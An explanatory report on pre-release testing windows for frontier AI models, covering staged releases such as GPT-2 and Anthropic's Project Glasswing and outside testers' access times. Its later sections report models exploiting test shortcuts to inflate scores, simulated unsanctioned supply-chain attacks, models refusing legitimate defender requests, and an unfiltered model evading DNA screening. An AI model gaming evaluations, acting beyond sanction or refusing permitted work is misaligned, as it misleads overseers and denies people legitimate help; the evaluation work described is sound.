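# Pre-release windows for frontier AI models: fixed or discretionary timing, and how predictable staged release has been

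## What is a pre-release window?

A pre-release window is a period before a frontier AI model's public release when named outsiders already have access to it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The outsiders may be government testers, private evaluators, or companies that want to fix security flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the model to exploit them. The window closes no later than general release, when any customer can use the model.

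For most of their short history, these windows rested on private agreements. The British government began building a testing team in November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. American officials launched their first partnerships with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Then in June 2026 President Trump set the American window at "up to 30 days" in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It remains open whether a legislature should fix the length in advance or officials and companies should settle it case by case. The answer depends a good deal on what people do during the window and which parts of it a rule can specify.

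### From training to general release

Some testing of a model happens before its training ends. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' safety policies by the evaluation group METR, lists a testing timetable among the policies' shared features, with tests during training, before deployment and after it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a developer's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with a different aim. During research the aim is containment, so engineers run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI had an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident showed that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security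 incident*.

Next, before any customer has access, employees use the model for real work inside the company. This is meant to test its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) and show how it behaves. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

Outside testers do not answer to the developer. In the United States the main government tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses their requests. The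 British counterpart is UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four private evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

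After the testers, trusted partners get the working model. These organisations receive it before the public, often so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through this stage in June 2026. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first offered the model only to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted.

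General release is usually the company's own decision. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, everyone in the approval process is inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The developer continues to assess the model after release, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and so does CAISI.

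Developers don't always follow this sequence. They can skip the stage with trusted partners, or run outside tests while their staff are already using the model.

### What the time is for

There are three separate reasons for having a window, and they call for different amounts of time.

One purpose of a pre-release window is to find dangers in the model. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the American review as giving agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive cyber uses. The UK AI Security Institute covers more areas. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. How long testing takes depends on how many tests there are and how many people can run them, so a reviewer can estimate it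 in advance, at least roughly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats analysing a risk, judging whether it is acceptable and reducing it as separate tasks. A window long enough for the analysis may be too short for the other two.

Another reason for a window is to repair the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes an early case in which Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had been working voluntarily with UK AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. What testers find can also raise the standard that the safeguards have to meet. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it concluded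 that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which under its own framework required stronger safeguards. Repair time is harder to predict than testing time, because engineers have to test each fix and may find another problem when they do. If a tester reports a serious flaw on the last day of a window, no time is left in the window to repair it.

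The remaining reason for a window is to give defenders time to patch their software. If a model is very good at finding vulnerabilities, defenders want to use it on their own systems before attackers can. Under the same June order, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The White House names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help. How long patching takes depends on thousands of organisations that neither the developer nor the tester controls. This purpose also conflicts with the other two over access, because testing a dangerous model is safest when few people have it, while patching goes faster when more defenders do.

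### The seven parts of a window

A window is fixed when a rule sets its start, length and end, and that rule is known before the developer submits the model. It is discretionary when an official or a company decides its length or end case by case. Most real arrangements are a mix, because a window has at least seven parts and rule-makers can fix some while leaving the rest open.

| Part of the window | A fixed version | A discretionary version |
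|---|---|---|
| Which models trigger it | A published number or test settles the matter | An official decides model by model, or uses a secret test |
| What starts the clock | A dated event, such as submission | The reviewer's view that the file is complete |
| Length | A stated number of days | As long as the reviewer thinks necessary |
| Stopping or extending the clock | Nobody can, or only on listed grounds and for a set time | The reviewer can pause whenever it wants more information |
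| Default at expiry | The rule names the outcome, release or continued block | No rule; the parties work it out on the day |
| Power to block release | None, or refusal only on stated grounds | Refusal on any ground the reviewer finds persuasive |
| Who learns the result | The rule lists the recipients and a date | The reviewer shares what it thinks appropriate |

The trigger can be the computing power used in training or the model's abilities, and each has drawbacks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favoured a computing threshold, then commonly set at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) over the whole of training, which a developer can calculate before it starts. Belfield granted that testing abilities would be more direct, but noted that people often discover them only after training or even deployment.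 He also accepted that the case for his scheme would weaken if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing. The June order instead judges models by ability, using a classified test of hacking skill. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, observed that officials could use such a test to widen or narrow the review without public notice. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry knew neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the choice of models as an open question.

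Counting the days in a window requires knowing when it starts. Submission is a firm date, but the American period counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order does not define this phrase. The 30 days are therefore for the government alone, and partners begin patching only after they end, before general release.

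The length of a pre-release window is easy to misread. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, although the Congressional Research Service shortened it to "a window of 30 days". A maximum also needs a default rule for what happens if the reviewer hasn't decided by day 30. Without one, the developer doesn't know whether it may go ahead after that day, so the timing is partly fixed at best.

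The default in turn depends on whether the reviewer can block a release. Belfield described a strong version of this power, which he called release gate regulation, in which a regulator authorises deployment based on independent tests and can require more tests, more safeguards or further training if the results are not good enough. If the rule also keeps the model blocked until the regulator acts, delay has the same effect as refusal. If the reviewer has no blocking power, the release can proceed without its response, at least legally.

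Who learns the test results varies. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier agreements between NIST and Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The UK AI Security Institute publishes some findings on named models. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on.

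### Mandatory and voluntary windows

A pre-release window can be voluntary or mandatory, and either kind can have fixed or open-ended timing. For example, a company might voluntarily sign a contract with a tester for exactly 30 days, while a statute might require developers to submit their models without limiting how long the regulator can take.

Britain's pre-deployment testing is voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

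The American framework is voluntary by its own terms, and the White House order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully create a mandatory scheme. Critics say the framework is no longer voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Both positions can be true, because a company may be legally free to refuse and still think it unwise to. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in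 coverage.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer finishes its own tests and gives a model to a government reviewer on 1 March. In this simplified case, the reviewer cannot block the release, and no trusted-partner stage follows the review. On 2 March, a customer that makes payroll software asks when it can start selling a product that runs on the new model.

Under a fixed 30-day rule, the window runs from submission, nobody can stop it, and the developer may release the model when it ends. If the developer submits a model on 1 March, and the count starts the next day, the last day is 31 March. The developer can then promise a 1 April release, and the customer can book its advertising for that date. However, the developer must wait the full 30 days even if the reviewer finishes in a week.

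Suppose instead that the rule allows a review of "up to 30 days", with no default outcome if the reviewer misses the deadline. The review might end on 8 March or on 31 March. If the reviewer is still working on 31 March, it is unclear whether the developer may release the model. The developer could decide that the time is up and release it anyway, but it would be guessing how officials would react. On 2 March, it can honestly give the customer only a target of early April, with a warning that the date may change. If the rule also allowed release when the reviewer hadn't responded by 31 March, the developer could promise 1 April at the latest and perhaps sooner, which is a better offer than the fixed rule allows.

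Under an open-ended rule, the developer can't give customers a release date. It can promise to share updates, or to give two weeks' notice once the review ends, but a careful customer will still base its plans on the old model.

Small changes to the fixed rule can undo its advantage. Suppose the reviewer can pause the review period while it waits for information. If it sends a question on 20 March and gets the answer on 27 March, the period now ends on 7 April, and the developer has broken its promise to the customer although everyone followed the rule. The same problem arises if the period stays at 30 days but the reviewer can block the release, and the model stays blocked if the reviewer has not decided by 31 March. The developer then knows when an answer is due, but it still can't promise the customer a release date, just as it couldn't under the open-ended rule.

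## How have developers staged releases themselves?

Developers staged releases years before any government set a window, and they have nearly always left the end date open. An early and much-debated case was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2's nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Until OpenAI published each of the larger versions, only the company and a few research partners could use it.

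OpenAI said it feared that people would use the larger versions, which wrote more reliably, to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The delay would let it study each size before deciding whether to release the next. It also hoped that researchers would use the time to prepare defences, and that the public would grow warier of what it read.

Four organisations studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In November, OpenAI published what it had learned. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The small difference between the two largest versions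 made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury centre showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it had been watching public forums and accepted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The public also had only the smaller versions, and how people used those was a poor guide to what they would do with the largest.

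In August, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. By then, OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model, according to VentureBeat. A group at Brown University published its own version, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so holding back the full version no longer did much to limit access to such models. OpenAI still continued the staged release, to give the field a complete test case.

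The window was discretionary: OpenAI had no timetable and set each release date as it went along. It adopted the phrase "staged release" only in May, three months after the first version came out. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time frame for staged releases and estimated that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Outsiders can also end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model on their own machines), but someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

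### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, selected organisations would get access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company explained its decision in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem.

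Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. It had no safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to develop them on a less capable model first. It also expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to build models with similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to fix important software first.

The programme had eleven named launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip or device makers Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom; the security or networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; the non-profit Linux Foundation; and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to roughly 50. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source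 security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the stage began before the public knew about it.

Anthropic never announced an end date for the stage. The only deadline in its launch announcement was for a public report within 90 days, which Anthropic published in half that time. The work was to "continue for many months". In May the company said it looked forward to a general release of similar models "in the near future", once it had far stronger safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had those safeguards yet.

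Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had called the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. The US government soon forced a suspension of access, but the decision to launch was Anthropic's. Customers who had read the 2 June post had little reason to expect a launch the following week, because Anthropic had tied the release to a condition and outsiders couldn't see how close the company was to meeting it.

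### What the partners found, and how much got fixed

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

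These figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when its model looks powerful. They also cover finding bugs more than fixing them. The best numbers on repair come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These are free, shared programs that other software depends on, and volunteers often maintain them.

| Step | High- or critical-severity bugs, to 22 May 2026 |
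|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked | 1,752 |
| Proved real | 1,587 |
| Proved real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The last two rows don't follow exactly from the ones above, because some maintainers asked to receive bugs that nobody had checked. Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, looked at bugs of every severity and got a lower rate of about 6%, because the 281 projects involved had patched 97 of the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

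In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and found it strange that almost nothing had been patched. He objected most to being asked to trust results that Anthropic would not publish in detail.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Many of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a bug becomes public. Some maintainers had probably fixed bugs without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first explanation is reasonable for a count taken so early, but it would no longer apply after a few months. The overload is a lasting problem.

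Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. At the launch, Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of many findings. These digital fingerprints reveal nothing about a flaw at the time, but they let the company prove later that it had found a real bug. Until then, outsiders can't use them to tell whether the programme is working.

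### From temporary stage to permanent tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, that gave vetted defenders more access to its models' hacking abilities and kept the standard safeguards for ordinary users. In April OpenAI added further levels, with stricter identity checks unlocking stronger abilities. Users at the top level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. Both companies saw similar risks, but OpenAI wanted to admit many verified users, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations.

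The order of release also differed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks before it offered vetted defenders the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). This kind of access isn't a pre-release window, because it gives defenders permission to do things that other customers can't, and they may get it after everyone else has the basic model.

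By August, models were refusing many legitimate requests from cyber defenders because developers were trying to keep criminals from getting the same help, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber and a two-tier version of Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, shows how a temporary stage can become permanent. In April 2026 OpenAI launched it as a research preview for qualified business customers in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure systems. The preview ended on 11 September, after nearly five months, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI then opened the model to eligible organisations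 worldwide and promised them future versions, but kept the eligibility checks instead of moving to general release.

Anthropic did much the same in October, turning a partner stage that had begun with no end date into a standing service. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access for security teams, and existing Glasswing members moved into one of them. A commentary on the announcement, *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), lists the levels as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

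The clearest example of a staged release came on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations must apply to use Mythos and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Outside cybersecurity and biology, the two perform about the same. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

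This arrangement spares most customers the delay of a partner stage. A company that makes payroll software can use Fable 5.2 on launch day without waiting for anyone to finish patching, though it still can't know the date in advance. A small security firm that fails the vetting may be worse off than under a temporary stage, because its wait has no end.

Permanent tiers also need safeguards that users can't reliably bypass. Anyone who finds a reliable way around Fable's restrictions has roughly what the vetted organisations have. And tiers work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, it could no longer decide who used the model or for what.

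### Does a head start help defenders?

Anthropic has described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to repair software before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not a partner, thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Whether the time was enough depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, fix it, and install the fix on users' machines.

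Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. Anthropic reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious one. That average may be too low, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them when Anthropic published it, and it leaves out the slower repairs that were still unfinished.

Installation times vary greatly, but security researchers usually wait around 45 days after a patch comes out before they publish the details, so that users have time to update. Using that as a rough allowance for installation, and adding two weeks to fix a flaw, gives 59 days. Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing was announced on 7 April.

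If Anthropic had reported a bug to a maintainer on the first day, and everything had gone at the average pace, users would have been protected four days before the date. If it had reported the bug a week later, they would have been protected only after the date. On 22 May, with 18 days left, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious bugs that it hadn't reported to anyone who could fix them.

Defenders' time to prepare may not have ended with the launch of Fable 5, however, since its safeguards were meant to prevent its use for hacking. It matters more when attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without protections. Counting from April, that would have given defenders roughly 8 to 14 months, enough for several rounds of patching. But nobody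 can schedule that date. Although a developer can decide when to release its own model, OpenAI learned with GPT-2 that competitors determine how long a delay remains useful.

A longer window also helps only if somebody has the capacity to use it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the bugs that Anthropic had sent them. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a longer process of private disclosure. The two groups of bugs may have differed in difficulty, but the size of the gap suggests that staff and ownership of the code matter at least as much as the length of the window.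 The customers' patches also show that defenders could do a great deal of repair work without the restricted model.

The head start clearly helped organisations that could repair their own products. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it found, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Open-source software benefited much less, at least in the first two months.

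Later evidence points the same way. By October, Glasswing partners had verified 129,000 findings, according to claudenews, who warned that verifying a vulnerability does not fix it. That month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts still saw repair as the main bottleneck. By then, Anthropic had begun to shift funding towards repair, with $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate patching.

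### Organisations left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies, and all eleven named partners are American. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications were not well represented. It widened access in steps over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Roughly 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
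| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, with limits on hacking and biology |
| 21 August | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Code scans run by Mythos 5, but not the model itself |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting | Tiered access to several models, including Mythos 5.1 |
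| 9 November | The general public, and vetted applicants | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for the applicants |

Organisations without early access to Mythos could still benefit from it. A hospital that runs Windows and Firefox, for example, benefits when Microsoft and Mozilla fix their products. Anthropic chose its partners partly on this basis, and estimated that an attack on most of the organisations in the June group could affect more than 100 million people.

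But the hospital has to install the patches, and Anthropic warned that models like Mythos make any delay more dangerous, because they cut the time and cost of exploiting a known flaw. Hospitals and small firms may also run software that no partner maintains, such as a booking system a local contractor wrote years ago, which nobody in Glasswing was likely to scan. The owner could use a public model, and Anthropic says many of these can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. The owner would still need somebody to check the results and write the fixes.

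Starting in the summer, developers tried to reach such organisations through the security products those organisations already buy. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic announced a similar plan in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Under Anthropic's plan, customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask the model for an attack. This is a sensible way to reconcile safety with wide access, since a hospital's IT team needs the fix much more than it needs the model. However, the plan came four and a half months after the first partners were announced, and Anthropic described the work as early.

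Foreign governments had less say than American ones. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials from the start and worked with the US government on the June expansion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access at that point, about eight weeks after the launch. Scientists outside the United States waited nearly five months for GPT-Rosalind. In June, when Anthropic's programme had about 200 members, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

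Choosing who gets early access also has commercial effects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, in an industry where firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. A security vendor with early access can offer customers something that a rival without it can't, and the rival has no obvious way to appeal the decision.

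*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed dealing with this through a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets a model early. The proposal predates all of these programmes and was mainly concerned with auditing. Testers chosen by the developer may worry that they will lose access next time if their findings are unflattering, and a board would remove that pressure. It could also decide whether a water company or a small security firm should have a place. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that an independent body might be the ideal home for this kind of work "in the medium term", but applications still went to Anthropic when it reorganised the programme in October.

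## How much time do outside testers get, and how much do they need?

Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before the company launched a public version. Outside safety testers usually get much less time. Since September 2024, documented testing periods have ranged from three working days to about four weeks, and most were nearer the short end.

### The record of access times

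The blogger miclchen collected the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to spring 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but most entries quote the original document. The table draws on those quotations, which come mainly from system cards (the reports developers publish with their models) and METR's evaluation reports. The last two rows draw on posts by SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks.

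| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
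| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (limited release) | SecureBio | Several versions, no dates in its summary |

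GPT-5 had the longest window in the table. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days.

These numbers are easy to misread, partly because they count days of access rather than days of work. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is eight calendar days but only six weekdays. Its automated tests could run around the clock. In the manual tests, three experts questioned the model about biology for about 22 hours in total, or roughly one working day each.

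A testing period given in "days" can mean calendar days or working days. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but we can't tell from the quotations whether it did.

Testers may also have a different version of the model from the one customers get. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and they give testers checkpoints, which are copies saved during that process. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practice varies even within one company. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6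 Sol.

The table is also a selective sample, because it includes only tests whose length somebody disclosed. Miclchen's list covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google's only entry, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, gives the time as "a number of weeks". Some models had no window to measure. For example, METR evaluated two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement.

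Testing time in mid-2026 is harder to measure in days. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June and published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. It described the testing before general release as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which could equally mean the number of tests or the number of days.

Older models were sometimes tested for longer, under looser arrangements. Outside experts began testing snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release on 13 May, and continued until late June. But OpenAI had recruited them individually to attack the model, and nobody published how long each of them had. The figures show that evaluators' time hasn't steadily grown since then, even though models have become much more capable, but they don't show that it has shrunk.

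### What fills the time

Before testing starts, the tester and developer sign a confidentiality agreement, then agree which versions of the model the tester will get and which safeguards will be switched off. Security arrangements now take longer to settle. After incidents during outside cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of such tests, decides on requests for internet access, isolates the model, handles login credentials and sets the conditions for stopping. Most of this can happen before the window opens if the developer and tester already know each other, but otherwise it uses up testing time.

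Next, testers try to get the model to perform at its best (elicitation). A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that supplies tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed ones. It also depends on how much computing the testers let it use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a tester who stops early can establish only a minimum for what the model can do.

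Refusals cause a similar problem. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had turned off its external filters, but the model still declined many of the harder tasks, so results on those were limited. For the next model, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, which has no filters and no trained habit of refusing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model had to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused. The railfree version found a known method that worked on most attempts against one commercial screening system, though it would be inconvenient in practice. No amount of extra time with the launch candidate alone would have been a good substitute for access to the railfree version.

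Testers can prepare many tasks in advance. The UK AI Security Institute designs its evaluations and even drafts the report before it gets the model, so that staff can start testing at once. But a new model can be too capable for the existing tests. GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts who had taken SecureBio's virology test, so that test is a poor guide to whether the next model is more dangerous. Testers then need harder tasks, each with a correct answer, a scoring method and some idea of how well people do. The slowest tests are studies of human volunteers, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

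After the tests are run, people must check the scores and decide what counts as a success, and faster computers don't remove this step. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek reported in July 2026 that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

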